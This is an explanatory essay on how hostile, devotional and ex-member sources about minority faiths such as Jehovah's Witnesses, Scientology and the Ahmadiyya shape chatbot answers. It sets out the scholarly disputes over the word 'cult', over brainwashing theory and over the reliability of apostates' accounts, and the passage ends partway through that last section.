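# How hostile, devotional and ex-member sources shape what AI models say about minority religions

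## Which faiths and which kinds of source are at issue?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, learn about religions from written text. For a small or recent religion, much of that text comes from interested parties, namely its opponents, the religion itself and people who have left it. What a chatbot says about such a religion depends partly on whose writing the model was trained on most, and partly on how its developers later adjusted its answers.

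Suppose a user asks whether Jehovah's Witnesses shun people who leave. A critic would say yes, and would probably add that shunning is a means of control, because members with doubts must weigh them against losing parents, children and friends. The organisation would say that Witnesses do not shun someone who merely drifts away. They keep their distance from baptised members whom the elders have removed for serious wrongdoing without repentance, and from those who formally resign, because they believe the Bible requires it. A former member might describe a sister who has not telephoned in ten years, or might describe leaving quietly and losing very little. A scholar would want to know what the written rule is, when it changed (the organisation relaxed parts of it in 2024), how far families follow it, and whether people who leave other strict communities fare any better.

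All four could be telling the truth, but they differ in purpose, and sources are usually labelled by their author's purpose or position. A polemical source is a text whose author sets out to oppose a religion, on religious, secular or political grounds. An apologetic source is a text in which a religious group or its members explain, defend or spread their religion. An ex-member source is an account by somebody who has left the group, whatever that person now feels about it.

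### The five faiths

Most scholars of religion use the term "new religious movement", or NRM, for a religion of recent origin that stands outside a society's established faiths. They have largely dropped "cult" because it is a term of abuse. The cutoff date for "new" is a matter of convention. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower*, the sociologist Eileen Barker (2011) describes the filing system of Inform, the information charity she founded at the London School of Economics, where the label is used only for groups that began after 1945. By that rule Scientology is an NRM, while Jehovah's Witnesses and Latter-day Saints belong with the older, mostly nineteenth-century movements. "Minority faith" is a wider term for any religion with few adherents in a given society or language. It fits all five religions below, at least in most places.

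Jehovah's Witnesses grew out of a Bible study movement that Charles Taze Russell led in Pennsylvania from the 1870s, and took their present name in 1931. They believe that God, whose name is Jehovah, will soon replace human governments with his own Kingdom, and they reject the doctrine of the Trinity. The organisation counts about nine million people active in preaching worldwide, which leaves out those who attend meetings but do not preach. Critics focus on shunning, the refusal of blood transfusions, and how elders have handled reports of child sexual abuse.

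The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints reports more than 17 million members, including many who no longer attend. Outsiders often call them Mormons. Joseph Smith founded the church in New York State in 1830, shortly after publishing the Book of Mormon, which believers accept as scripture alongside the Bible. They believe that God restored original Christianity through Smith, that living prophets still lead the church, and that family bonds can continue after death. Disputes about the church concern Smith's historical claims, the polygamy it officially renounced in 1890, its exclusion of Black men from the priesthood until 1978, and whether other Christians should regard it as Christian.

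L. Ron Hubbard, an American science fiction writer, published *Dianetics* in 1950, and the first Church of Scientology opened a few years later. Scientologists believe that a person is an immortal spirit, or thetan, and that traces of painful past experiences hold it back. An "auditor" questions the member about these experiences in sessions that members normally pay for. The church has claimed millions of members, but the 2021 censuses recorded no more than about two thousand Scientologists in Australia and a similar number in England and Wales. Critics object to the fees and to the church's treatment of staff, defectors and opponents. Governments have also disputed whether it is a religion, and Barker notes that the church has gone to court around the world to win that status, which can bring tax exemption.

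The Bahá'í Faith began in nineteenth-century Persia. Its founder, Bahá'u'lláh, announced in 1863 that he was the latest in a line of divine messengers that includes Moses, Jesus and Muhammad, and he taught the unity of God, of the religions and of humankind. Bahá'í institutions report more than five million believers, while demographers of religion have estimated seven million or more. The Iranian state does not recognise the faith and imprisons its adherents, and many Muslims reject any claim to revelation after Muhammad. In Britain, the Bahá'ís were one of nine mainstream communities in the Inter Faith Network, a national body for dialogue between religions. The faith has fewer critics in the West, and they usually object to the all-male membership of the governing Universal House of Justice and its handling of dissent.

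Mirza Ghulam Ahmad founded the Ahmadiyya movement in 1889 at Qadian, in the Punjab of British India, and claimed to be the Messiah and Mahdi whom Muslims expect. His followers regard themselves as Muslims, but most other Muslims do not, because Ahmad also claimed a kind of prophethood. Pakistan amended its constitution in 1974 to classify Ahmadis as non-Muslims, and in 1984 it made it a crime for them to call themselves Muslims. The community claims tens of millions of members and outside estimates commonly run from ten to twenty million, but nobody has a reliable count. Pakistan's 2023 census recorded fewer than 200,000 Ahmadis, but they have a strong reason not to identify themselves in it, because doing so in effect means accepting a listing as non-Muslims.

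### Barker's list of sources

Inform opened in January 1988 with support from the Home Office and the mainstream British Churches. By January 2011 it had files on just over 4,000 organisations, around a thousand of them new religious movements active in the United Kingdom. Barker writes that its material comes from scholars, the movements themselves, former members, members' friends and relatives, groups that monitor "cults", the media, and people who contact Inform with questions. Staff also visit movements and conduct interviews. After years of comparing such accounts, Barker found that everyone builds a slightly different picture of a movement, and that the differences reflect their interests.

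Members tend to write about what is good in their movement and leave out its scandals. Their writings are the obvious place to learn what the movement teaches, but they are weak evidence of how it treats people. A movement that keeps researchers out can also leave them dependent on other people's accounts. In the 1970s, a young member of the Unification Church, the religion of the Korean preacher Sun Myung Moon, complained to Barker that a sociologist was about to give a paper on the Church based only on the media and one disaffected former member. Barker replied that the sociologist had little alternative, since the Church did not open itself to scholars. She was able to begin a study there on her own terms about two years later.

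Opponents make the opposite selection. Some belong to the countercult movement, which consists of Christian organisations that oppose other religions as doctrinally false. Others belong to the secular anti-cult movement, which objects to groups it considers coercive or harmful. FAIR, an English anti-cult group founded in 1976, was Barker's chief antagonist for years. Its chair left out some facts as a matter of policy, even though he knew them. When he complained about a statement of Barker's, she asked what was wrong with it. He said that nothing was, but that by mentioning features that might look benign she was "muddying the waters", and that "People cannot hear you unless you have a clear message."

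Former members have seen things that no outsider can, and scholars argue over how far to rely on them. Former members' accounts also vary more than their audiences expect. At one FAIR meeting, four of them said that the ideology and the members' enthusiasm had attracted them, but that they had later become disillusioned or just wanted to move on. The audience, mostly relatives of converts, pressed them to describe brainwashing. One woman stood up and shouted that they did not want to hear this, and several others agreed. Barker traces her decision to set up Inform to that meeting. The meeting also suggests that ex-member sources are filtered, because a mild account of leaving is probably less likely to find an organiser or publisher.

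Relatives see a convert's change from the outside, and in Britain many of them took their explanation of it from FAIR, which also fed information to the press. A mother, a newspaper and an anti-cult leaflet may therefore look like three sources but be only one. Journalists also favour shocking stories over everyday ones. Barker gives the example of suicide, where reporters will mention that a man who killed himself belonged to a "cult" but are unlikely to mention that he was an Anglican. After two or three such stories, readers start to wonder what the cult does to people. News reports rarely include the comparison that would answer this, between the suicide rate in the movement and the rate among people of similar age and background.

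Scholars add comparisons of that sort. Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a residential Unification workshop in the London area in 1979, where recruits were supposedly subjected to irresistible brainwashing. About 90 per cent did not join, and most of those who did left of their own accord within two years. Listeners inundated a radio station when she said that Britain had fewer than 150 Unificationists, since people commonly believed there were tens of thousands.

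Scholars also select what they report, as Barker openly acknowledges. Inform's staff choose what seems useful to the enquirer and usually omit details such as what members eat for breakfast. They also decline on principle to judge whether a belief is true or a movement good, though the enquirer may have wanted to know that. In *Defender of faiths*, an interview with Laurie Taylor, Barker conceded that she is "to some extent" the cult apologist her opponents call her, because she tries to show how normal and unthreatening most new religions are. She added that some have been a real threat to their members and to the public. Barker's earlier article *The scientific study of religion?* (1995) extends the comparison of interests to the law and therapists, and considers how researchers may alter the groups they study.

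An error can pass through several of these sources and end up looking like a fact. When the prosecution called Barker as an expert witness against a guru, the defence told the jury that someone had likened her to a Nazi doctor at Auschwitz. The claim came from a Wikipedia article, which cited a book by two anti-cult writers. Barker discovered that the book made the comparison about medical professionals who belonged to cults, and attacked her later on the same page.

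### From text to answer

Wikipedia articles, sermons, leaflets, court reports and forum posts can all go into pretraining, the first stage in making a language model. OpenAI's *Responsible and safe use of AI* (2026) says that developers train models on vast amounts of publicly available text and other data so that the models can predict and generate language. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to what comes next, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that did come next slightly more probable. Over a very large body of text, the model picks up facts, associations and tones of voice together. Training rewards good prediction of a polemic as much as good prediction of a monograph, so what the model learns about a group depends partly on the source mix, meaning the shares of polemical, apologetic, ex-member, scholarly and news text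 in what it has read about that group.

In post-training, the next stage, developers train the model further on sample answers, ratings of its answers and written rules, which turns a text predictor into an assistant with a consistent manner. Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* stresses the importance of this stage, since the values that developers build in through guardrails and corrective tuning shape what chatbots tell people about abortion, end-of-life care or grief. For questions about a minority faith, post-training might teach a model to attribute accusations to the people who make them, or to avoid the word "cult". It is a less obvious remedy when the training data contains very little about the group.

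With retrieval, the system fetches documents when the user asks a question, often by web search, and the model uses them to answer. The answer therefore depends heavily on which documents are available. lifePR's *70 Millionen Anfragen mit Glaubensbezug pro Woche auf ChatGPT* describes AdventAI, a Seventh-day Adventist system that draws on more than 1,100 books, including works by the church's co-founder Ellen White, and gives references with every answer. A user who checks every reference may still see Adventism mainly as Adventists present it. An open web search is not limited to a fixed collection and may return the movement's own site, a critic's or a newspaper's, depending on how the search engine ranks them.

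### How many people ask

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published an analysis of ChatGPT use from September 2025 to September 2026. It put religion-related requests at more than 70 million a week, according to RELEVANT's *ChatGPT Gets More Than 70 Million Religion Questions a Week*. About 22 million of these concerned the study of religious texts, 16 million concerned practices and holidays, and about the same number concerned beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. The breakdown by religion in The Christian Post's *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly* (2026) gives Islam about 45 per cent, Christianity 34, Hinduism 4, Judaism 2 and Buddhism 1.

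Many of these users are evidently asking about their own religion. Nearly half of the messages about Christianity dealt with Bible passages, and requests about Islam rose around Ramadan and Eid al-Adha. In an Ipsos survey of 1,011 American adults in August 2026, 15 per cent of those who use AI had studied scripture with it, 13 per cent had generated prayers and 11 per cent had sought spiritual guidance, according to NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026). A conservative Christian near Dallas, interviewed by NPR, asks AI about the end times and then checks the answers against his Bible. Somebody who is curious about a neighbour's unfamiliar religion may not know which book or website to check.

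OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". The question about shunning is a factual one about how people behave, so a chatbot can answer it without judging religious truth. It still has to give more weight to some accounts than to others.

It is not known how often users ask about the smaller faiths. The five religions in the breakdown make up 86 per cent of requests, which leaves nearly ten million a week for all other religions and, presumably, for questions about religion in general. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI's Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asked on behalf of Pagans and witches how OpenAI recognises and counts requests about their practices. Questions about Jehovah's Witnesses and Latter-day Saints may also be counted under Christianity, and counting questions about Ahmadis under Islam takes a side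 in the dispute over whether Ahmadis are Muslims, which Pakistan's parliament tried to settle in 1974. If one request in a thousand concerned the five minority faiths together, there would be about 70,000 such requests a week.

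## Why do scholars disagree over the words "cult" and "new religious movement"?

Most ordinary words for small religions imply a position in a religious dispute, as does counting Ahmadis as Muslims. "Cult" is the hardest because sociologists, evangelical Protestants and the parents of converts have each meant something different by it. If two writers call Scientology a cult, one may mean only that its teachings were new, and the other that it ruins people's lives.

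### A technical term in sociology

"Cult" comes from the Latin *cultus*, worship, and historians still use it neutrally when they write of the cult of a saint. Early in the twentieth century, the German theologian Ernst Troeltsch sorted Christian groups into churches, which take in most of a society and adapt to it, and sects, which are stricter and which people choose to join. His third type, mysticism, covered people who seek personal religious experience with little organisation. The American sociologist Howard Becker later used "cult" for groups of this mystical kind, which are small and loosely organised and whose members care mainly about private belief. In Becker's sense, a circle of friends who read about astrology would be a cult, but Jehovah's Witnesses would not, because they are organised under elders and a Governing Body.

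The American sociologists Rodney Stark and William Sims Bainbridge instead defined the terms by a group's origin. In their usage, a sect breaks away from an existing religion, while a cult introduces something new to a society, whether invented there or brought from abroad. Psychiatric Times' *Clinical Update on Cults* (1996) describes the historical meanings of the two words in much the same way. Stark and Bainbridge also divided cults by how far people take part. An audience cult has readers or listeners, a client cult has customers, and a cult movement is a complete religious organisation. Scientology has been all three, since Hubbard first had readers for *Dianetics*, then customers for auditing, and then a church.

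Jehovah's Witnesses are a sect by origin, because Russell's Bible students came out of American Protestantism. The Bahá'í Faith was a cult when it reached Chicago in the 1890s, only because it was foreign there. Latter-day Saints are harder to place, since they broke with the Protestant churches and also brought a new scripture. None of these classifications depends on how a group treats people. Few readers outside sociology know that, and Bainbridge later said he regretted using the word "cult".

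### False teaching and coercion

The countercult movement took shape in the United States in the 1940s, mostly among evangelical Protestants. Its writers define a cult as a group that claims to be Christian but rejects essential doctrines such as the Trinity, and many also apply the word to other religions. Walter Martin's handbook *The Kingdom of the Cults* (1965) has chapters on Jehovah's Witnesses, Mormons and Bahá'ís. Because this test is theological, readers who do not share the doctrine have no reason to accept its results. An honest, kindly group that is easy to leave may count as a cult, while an abusive congregation with orthodox beliefs does not.

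The secular anti-cult movement developed from the late 1960s among relatives of young converts, who could not believe that someone they knew had changed so much by free choice. It gained urgency on 18 November 1978, when Jim Jones led more than 900 followers to their deaths at Jonestown in Guyana. Its members judge a group by what it does to people. *Report of the Task Force on Deceptive and Indirect Techniques of Persuasion* (Singer, Goldstein and colleagues, 1986) gives such a definition. It was written for the American Psychological Association by a task force chaired by Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist at Berkeley. The report defines a "totalist" cult as a group that shows excessive devotion to a person, idea or thing, and uses unethical manipulation to advance its leaders' goals, to the actual or possible detriment of members, their families or the community. Its examples of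 manipulation include isolation from friends, exhaustion, group pressure and control of information.

Two members of the task force, Louis West and Michael Langone, also published the definition under their own names in almost the same words. Nearly forty years later, an Australian parliamentary committee's report, *Recruitment methods and impacts of cults and 'organised fringe groups'* (Parliament of Victoria, 2025), quoted their version as one that researchers widely use. The definition has lasted partly because it is so broad. Whoever applies it has to decide which devotion is "excessive" and which persuasion "unethical", and since possible detriment is enough, a critic can use the label without showing that anyone was harmed.

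The International Cultic Studies Association finds three common elements in definitions of "cult": a controlling leader, high levels of manipulation, and reports of abuse from large numbers of former members. It concedes that each is a matter of degree. The evidence for manipulation also comes from former members and outside observers, so by these criteria, whether a group counts as a cult depends heavily on what former members and critics report.

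### "New religious movement" and its critics

During the 1970s many scholars stopped using "cult" because they wanted to describe a group before deciding whether to condemn it. Japanese scholars had studied "new religions" since the Second World War, and by the end of the 1970s "new religious movement" was the usual academic term in English. After about eighty members of the Branch Davidians, a small Adventist offshoot, died in and around the 1993 siege of their home near Waco, Texas, some scholars argued that officials, journalists and former members had made the deaths more likely by treating the group as a cult. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion, objected that the word dehumanises members and their children.

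The word "new" fits some of these groups badly. Scientology is the only one of the five faiths that counts as new by Inform's cut-off date. The word also contradicts a central belief of some believers. Ahmadis believe that Ghulam Ahmad revived Islam, and Latter-day Saints believe that Joseph Smith restored the church of the apostles.

The word "religious" in "new religious movement" is hard to apply. Teachers of Transcendental Meditation have long presented it as a technique and denied that it is a religion, whereas Scientologists have gone to court to have Scientology recognised as one. Singer and colleagues pointed out that a purely religious term leaves out political and therapeutic groups. One of their cases was the Center for Feeling Therapy in Los Angeles, which lasted roughly ten years and had about 350 patients living near one another. More than a hundred former patients complained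 of fraud, sexual misconduct or abuse.

They objected mainly that the softer name hides harm. They argued that new religions are not just younger than old ones but also often lack institutions that hold leaders to account. They accepted "new religious movement" only for groups that were unorthodox but fairly benign, so in their usage, calling Scientology one implies that it is fairly benign. The *CultWatcher Handbook 2026* (2026), from the Australian support group CIFS, defends the word "cult" for a similar reason. It says that dropping the word can make light of what people went through, and that "cult" is often the first word survivors come across. People looking for help after leaving a group are unlikely to search for "new religious movement".

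Scholars who use "new religious movement" usually view the groups they describe more favourably than those who use "cult", according to Kent and Lindquist (2020) in *Contextualizing Debates About Brainwashing Within the Discipline of Sociology*. Stephen Kent is a long-standing critic of several such groups, and he and Kelsey Lindquist tried to stay neutral by writing "controversial religions". But whether a religion is controversial depends on who opposes it, and the Bahá'í Faith is far more controversial in Tehran than in London.

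### The brainwashing dispute

Much of the disagreement over "cult" is about whether some groups change people's minds by a special process. If they do, the anti-cult definition describes a real class of organisation, but if they win and keep members much as other demanding religions do, the word adds little beyond disapproval.

Edward Hunter, a journalist who also worked for the CIA, brought "brainwashing" into English around 1950 as a translation of a Chinese phrase. Psychiatrists and psychologists then studied Chinese "thought reform" and the indoctrination of prisoners in the Korean War. In the 1970s, parents and therapists thought they saw the same process in young people who had joined the Unification Church or the Hare Krishnas.

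Singer's position was more careful than the popular version. She and her colleagues accepted that converts to cults rarely faced the threats of violence found in Korean camps, that brainwashing was one end of a continuum of influence, and that a convert's personality mattered. They thought systematic deception, combined with pressure that recruits did not recognise, set cults apart. They drew mainly on clinical reports and surveys. In one survey, 36 per cent of 66 former Unification Church members said they had had serious emotional problems after leaving. However, interviews with more than a hundred members of various groups had found little sign of impairment.

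The task force admitted that all these studies had serious flaws, and that nobody had the data to compare harm in cults with harm in the wider population. It still concluded that a significant percentage of members were clearly harmed. It suggested picking ten to fifteen groups at random from existing lists and studying them in depth.

Thomas (1986), in *APA Memorandum on Brainwashing 1986*, told the task force that most of the Association's Board of Social and Ethical Responsibility for Psychology thought the draft a good report. The board changed course after two outside experts and two of its own members reviewed it. On 11 May 1987 the American Psychological Association (1987) informed Singer's group that the report lacked "the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" it required. One outside reviewer, Jeffrey Fisher of the University of Connecticut, wrote that the claim about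 a significant percentage rested on no data, and that defining a totalist cult did not show that any particular group was one. He also called the reasoning polemical and ridiculous in a passage that asked whether Charles Manson's followers, who committed a series of murders in 1969, should count as a "new religion". The other, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi of the University of Haifa, denied that brainwashing was a recognised theoretical concept, though he added that he had no sympathy for Moon or Scientology.

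The board also wrote in its letter that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, a statement that many later accounts leave out. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* gives examples of writers who treated the letter as a ruling on the theory. For instance, a report presented at a 1997 press conference in Washington stated that the board had found that mind-control theories were not part of accepted psychological science. The board had made a narrower judgement, rejecting one earlier report for poor science.

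A lawsuit by two former members, David Molko and Tracy Leal, against the Unification Church adds to the confusion. The Association signed a brief in the case that challenged the scientific standing of Singer's theory. CESNUR's *Documents on Brainwashing Controversies and the APA* dates the brief to 10 February 1987 and the motion to withdraw from the case to 27 March. CESNUR is an Italian centre for the study of new religions whose founder, Massimo Introvigne, is a leading opponent of brainwashing theory. The American Psychological Association (1989) later said that its directors had voted narrowly to withdraw on procedural grounds, because the task force had not yet reported, and that it had never found the brief wrong in substance. Within about three months, the Association both withdrew from the brief and rejected a report that supported the theory.

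In *The making of a moonie*, Barker (1984) asked whether people joined the Unification Church by choice or through brainwashing. According to the historian Clive Field, her samples were 224 British members, 217 people who attended workshops and 1,621 who applied to attend, and the publicly funded Social Science Research Council sponsored her work. A reviewer in The Spectator (1984) called the book detached and professional, and noted that she had sat in on workshops and interviewed both members and people who nearly joined. About a tenth of her workshop guests joined, but most of those soon left, and fewer than 4 per cent of all the guests were still members after two years.

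American figures were similar. For *Psychological induction into the large-group*, the psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed people through a 21-day series of Unification Church workshops. After the first two days, 71 per cent left, and 9 per cent eventually joined. Those who joined had weaker personal ties outside the group than those who dropped out late.

Anti-cult writers replied that 4 per cent was a remarkable result for a short workshop. They argued that only about 1 per cent of the people at Billy Graham's evangelistic rallies came forward, and that those people then went home to their jobs and families. Recruiters around San Francisco had also often concealed which church they belonged to, and misleading people about that is wrong even if nine out of ten leave. The figures rule out a technique that works on nearly everyone who attends, but they cannot show why the few stayed. Psychiatric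 Times published a compromise model in which a recruit's decision depends on both the group's manipulation and the recruit's own needs, each of which can be high or low. Galanter's finding about weak outside ties would fit this model.

Benjamin Zablocki, an American sociologist, tried to restate the idea of brainwashing so that researchers could test it. In *The Blacklisting of a Concept* (1997), he complained that the word had become too emotionally charged for calm discussion. In *Exit Cost Analysis*, he treated brainwashing as one of several things that may make a movement hard to leave. His full theory, published in a 2001 book and reprinted in Zablocki (2005), covers only what happens after people join. He assumes that a charismatic leader can attract recruits by ordinary means. In his account, the group may then use brainwashing to turn some of them into "deployable agents" who keep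 obeying when nobody is watching.

In the first of three phases, the group strips away the member's old identity through repeated confession and unpredictable swings between attack and affection. The member then comes to rely on the group for beliefs and comfort, and finally takes on a new self in a symbolic death and rebirth. Zablocki predicts that people who go through this process will accept the leader's changing beliefs uncritically and depend on the group for their self-esteem. Both effects should raise their "exit costs", meaning how hard it feels to leave. In principle, the smallest bribe that would persuade a member to leave measures these costs. A member who would leave for $1,000 has lower exit costs than one who would refuse anything under $1,000,000.

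Zablocki lists twelve hypotheses, some of which could clearly be proved wrong. He expects brainwashing only in groups that claim control over members' whole lives, though not in all of them. If members obey only while the programme lasts, it has not produced deployable agents. He also argues that running the programme makes economic sense only where it costs the group less than the group saves by watching its members less closely.

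His definition covers the attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Kent and Lindquist attribute part of the long dispute to confusion over this point, since some writers use the term for a programme that an organisation runs and others for the mental state of a person who has been through it. Barker's drop-out rates are strong evidence against a reliable method of recruitment, but much weaker evidence against Zablocki, who is concerned with what later happens to a minority of members.

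The psychologist Dick Anthony answered Zablocki in the same 2001 book with a 103-page critique, arguing that the theory was a disguised version of the old claim that members lose their free will. Zablocki broke the critique into 98 propositions and judged that none was at once correct, relevant to his theory and a challenge to it. He was not an impartial judge, but he was right that a theory of social pressure need not deny free will. Anthony's better point was that no measurements had shown that people find it harder to leave these groups than to leave other movements. Bainbridge, reviewing the book, complained that none of its papers used quantitative data or formally tested a theory.

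Any such test would also have to distinguish psychological dependence from the fear of losing family and friends. A Jehovah's Witness who no longer believes the teaching may stay simply to avoid being shunned. Such a member has a lot to lose by leaving, which can explain the decision to stay without a theory of brainwashing.

Kent and Lindquist suggest that Barker herself has since more or less settled the question of free will. In 2013 she wrote about a convicted terrorist whom others had groomed as a suicide bomber. She thought social pressures had arguably controlled the woman's mind to an "almost irresistible and irreversible degree", and that something similar might happen in some closed communities. This narrows the gap between the camps, but we can learn little about ordinary congregations from one would-be suicide bomber.

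### "Apologists" and "bashers"

Critics use "cult apologist" for a scholar who defends groups while claiming only to study them. Their first objection is about money. Kent and Lindquist describe how movements seeking respectability sponsor academic events and take on scholars as consultants. Critics often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese group whose members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Weeks after the attack, the group paid for two American scholars of new religions to visit Japan, where they spoke up for its rights. Beit-Hallahmi, who had been scathing about Singer's report, also became one of the fiercest accusers of alleged apologists. By 2001 he was calling colleagues "collaborationists" and objecting to payments they had not disclosed.

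The accusers also point to personal ties. Anthony was a committed devotee of the Indian spiritual teacher Meher Baba, and his frequent co-author Thomas Robbins was less deeply involved in the same movement. They said so in print in 1974. Kent and Lindquist suspect that Anthony rejected brainwashing as an account of his own experience and then of everyone else's. But two prominent defenders of the concept, Alexandra Stein and Janja Lalich, each spent years in a political group that they now call a cult. Personal history could explain either pair's views equally well, so it is a poor way to decide between them.

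Experts on both sides have earned money by testifying in court. Robbins warned that scholars could make lucrative careers as professional witnesses, and that litigation pushes them towards more extreme claims. Fisher had also seen psychologists' self-interest in parts of Singer's report, and therapists do have a stake in how many people need treatment after leaving a group.

Access is a separate problem. A researcher who wants to study a group from the inside needs its permission, and may hesitate to publish anything that would lead the group to withdraw it. Singer and colleagues suspected that some movements had courted academics and supplied them with cheerful volunteers. In two of the studies they reviewed, psychological tests suggested that members were trying to look good. Bainbridge, by contrast, complained that several anti-cult contributors to the 2001 book seemed to have relied on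 former members and never studied a group directly.

Both charges apply to Barker in part. Public research money paid for her main study, but she needed the Unification Church's consent, and the Church had good reason to welcome her finding. However, the finding was a count, and Galanter's similar figures from America give it some independent support. Separate research examines how far former members' accounts can replace access to a group.

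Zablocki and Robbins disagreed about brainwashing but edited *Misunderstanding Cults* (2001) together. They wanted to restore a moderate position between two camps they called "cult bashers" and "cult apologists". In their view, the bashers worried chiefly about leaders exploiting individuals, and the apologists about governments repressing religions. They thought both fears were reasonable, and that the same group could be both a genuine exercise of religious freedom and an opportunity for unchecked exploitation.

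The book included both camps, but they engaged little with each other. Several invited authors withdrew before publication, among them the sociologist James Richardson, who thought that their absence tilted the result towards the anti-cult side. Only two contributors, Kent and Lorne Dawson, formally replied to each other. Another reviewer, Anson Shupe, felt that the writers were addressing readers who already agreed with them. David Bromley argued in his chapter that evidence might never settle the dispute, because it was closer to a political one. That seems too pessimistic about questions such as how many recruits leave within two years, which researchers have counted, but it fits the question of what to call the groups.

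### What each word commits a speaker to

In popular use, someone who calls a group a cult is accusing it of manipulating or harming people, which requires evidence. Countercult authors use the word to make a claim about doctrine, so they need a doctrinal argument. Sociologists of Stark and Bainbridge's school use it to describe a group's origins, so they need only show where the group came from. Readers will usually hear the accusation whichever meaning was intended. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled on similar language in 2002, in a case about official warnings against the Osho movement, the followers of the Indian guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh. It allowed the government to say "sect" but not "destructive" or "pseudo-religious".

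Calling a group a "new religious movement" means claiming that it is recent and that it is a religion. Many listeners will also infer that the complaints against it are not very serious. Whether a group is a "minority religion" depends on its share of the local population, so Latter-day Saints are a minority in Texas but the dominant church in Utah. In Pakistan, "minority" is the official word for non-Muslims. Ahmadis consider themselves Muslims, so those who accept the word concede that they are not Muslim.

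The term "high-control group" has become more common because it refers to conduct. In the state of Victoria, a parliamentary inquiry began in April 2025 with "cults" in its title, but its committee ended up rejecting the word for use in law. The Parliament of Victoria's *Coercion and harm in high-control groups* (2026) argues that nobody agrees on a definition, that the label could infringe human rights, and that it draws attention to a group's beliefs rather than its actions. The committee preferred "coercive high-control group" and recommended a new criminal offence of group-based coercion. Prosecutors would have to show a pattern of conduct; dress codes or demands for money would not be enough alone. The Family Survival Trust's *Coercive Control in Cultic Groups in the United Kingdom* (2025) makes a similar argument by comparing such groups to abusive partners, whom British law can already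 punish for coercive control.

This vocabulary is easier to check than "cult", because a claim that a group restricts its members' contacts or medical care can be shown to be wrong. But it doesn't define how much control is "high", and a convent or a military academy might qualify on several counts. Applying it also depends on who gives evidence. The Parliament of Victoria's *Inquiry into the recruitment methods and impacts of cults* (2026) reports 291 submissions and 317 replies to an anonymous questionnaire. Psychological harm appeared in 94.9 per cent of the replies, but people chose whether to answer, so the figure cannot show how common such harm is among members. The new term has not replaced the accusation that a group is a cult, either. Steven Hassan, a former Unification Church member who has campaigned against cults for decades, welcomed the findings as a landmark in *Inside Australia's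 Landmark Cult Inquiry Report* (2026).

Each camp favours its own noun, so the word that appears most often for a group in a language model's training data partly reflects who has written most about it. Avoiding category words does not quite solve the problem, because names are disputed too. "Church of Scientology" implies a religious status that some governments have refused to recognise, and the leaders of the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints have asked people since 2018 to stop saying "Mormon Church". Pakistani law refers to Ahmadis as "Qadianis", after the town where their movement began, and Ahmadis regard that name as an insult.

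## How far can former members' accounts be trusted?

Critics who call a group "high-control" usually rely on people who have left it. Former members know what went on in closed meetings and private interviews, but they may also want to justify themselves or hurt the group, and some learned to tell their story among the group's opponents. From the late 1970s, several leading sociologists of religion treated such accounts as close to worthless, while others replied that the field was ignoring some of its best informants. Neither side did much to check whether particular accounts were true. Judges and a royal commission later had to check, and they questioned current members as well.

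### The apostate's story

Sociologists use "apostate" for a former member who publicly opposes the group, which many former members never do. Bryan Wilson, an Oxford sociologist who had studied sects for forty years, made the bluntest case against believing apostates in *Apostates and New Religious Movements*, a four-page text dated December 1994. He argued that apostates have to explain two embarrassing decisions, joining the group and then turning against it, and that a familiar story explains both. In this story, the convert was lonely or depressed, members won him over with false promises and took his labour or money, and he eventually came to his senses. The story puts the blame on the group and lets him return to ordinary society as a victim who can warn others. Newspapers like it too, and reporters tend to bring up old scandals whenever a new one breaks. Wilson concluded that neither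 a sociologist nor a court could "readily" treat an apostate as a reliable source.

This argument from motive works better for some statements than for others. Someone embarrassed about having joined may well exaggerate the recruiters' cunning, but has much less reason to invent the price of a course or the date of a meeting. Wilson also names only one person whose story turned out to be false, Maria Monk, whose lurid book about a Montreal convent appeared in 1836. According to *The History of Credibility Attacks Against Former Cult Members* (Kent and Swanson, 2017), her book was fiction made to look like a former member's account. Her case shows that people forge such accounts, but it isn't evidence about genuine ones.

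Kent and Swanson add that Scientology published the booklet. That does not make the argument wrong, but the booklet warns about sources with an interest in the outcome, and Scientology has one too. Kent and Swanson also read the booklet as a total rejection of apostates' evidence, which is a little unfair. It qualifies its claim with the word "readily" and includes a passage from Wilson's 1990 book that asks only for "circumspection".

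In the same 1990 book, he observed that converts learn to describe their conversion in language the group approves of and gradually drop details that do not fit. If so, a current member's story needs the same care as an apostate's. The sociologist Marybeth Ayella wrote more generally in 1993 that a person's current social circle strongly shapes their account of joining or leaving. Michael Langone, a psychologist on the critics' side, asked why scholars spoke of leavers' "atrocity tales" but never of members' "benevolence tales".

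### Bromley's three ways of leaving

The sociologist David Bromley, in his edited volume *The Politics of Religious Apostasy* (1998), sorts former members by the role they take on when they leave. A defector negotiates an exit with the organisation, largely on its terms, and accepts most of the blame for the failed membership. A whistleblower takes a specific complaint to an outside body such as a regulator. An apostate joins the organisation's opponents and tells a story of capture and escape. Bromley thought the role depends heavily on how much the public trusts the organisation, because a widely trusted organisation can settle departures in private, while one the public already considers subversive has organised opponents looking for witnesses.

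Suppose a treasurer discovers that his organization's leader has spent donations on a holiday home. In a respected church, he might speak quietly to the bishop and resign. In a private clinic, he might write to the tax authorities. In a small, unpopular sect, he would probably find a campaign group and a journalist eager to hear about the house and other matters. Bromley's typology helps explain why his account would sound so different in each case, but it can't be used to determine whether the leader bought the house.

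In 1979 Bromley, Anson Shupe and Joseph Ventimiglia studied how stories by former Unification Church members turned the public against the Church. They wrote that for their purposes it did not matter whether the stories were true, which is reasonable in a study of persuasion. Kent and Swanson trace how this became a habit of ignoring what the stories said altogether. By 1981 Shupe wrote that movements' opponents recruit apostates to supply evidence, "however embellished and exaggerated", and make some up if they cannot find any. Robert Balch, another sociologist, objected in 1985 that some of the horror stories turn out to be true. He wondered whether reporters could have exposed the Watergate scandal using Bromley and Shupe's approach.

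Bromley later conceded, in the 1998 book, that a moderate former member may combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's detachment. He was responding to Lewis Carter, who had studied the Rajneesh commune in Oregon and found such people useful.

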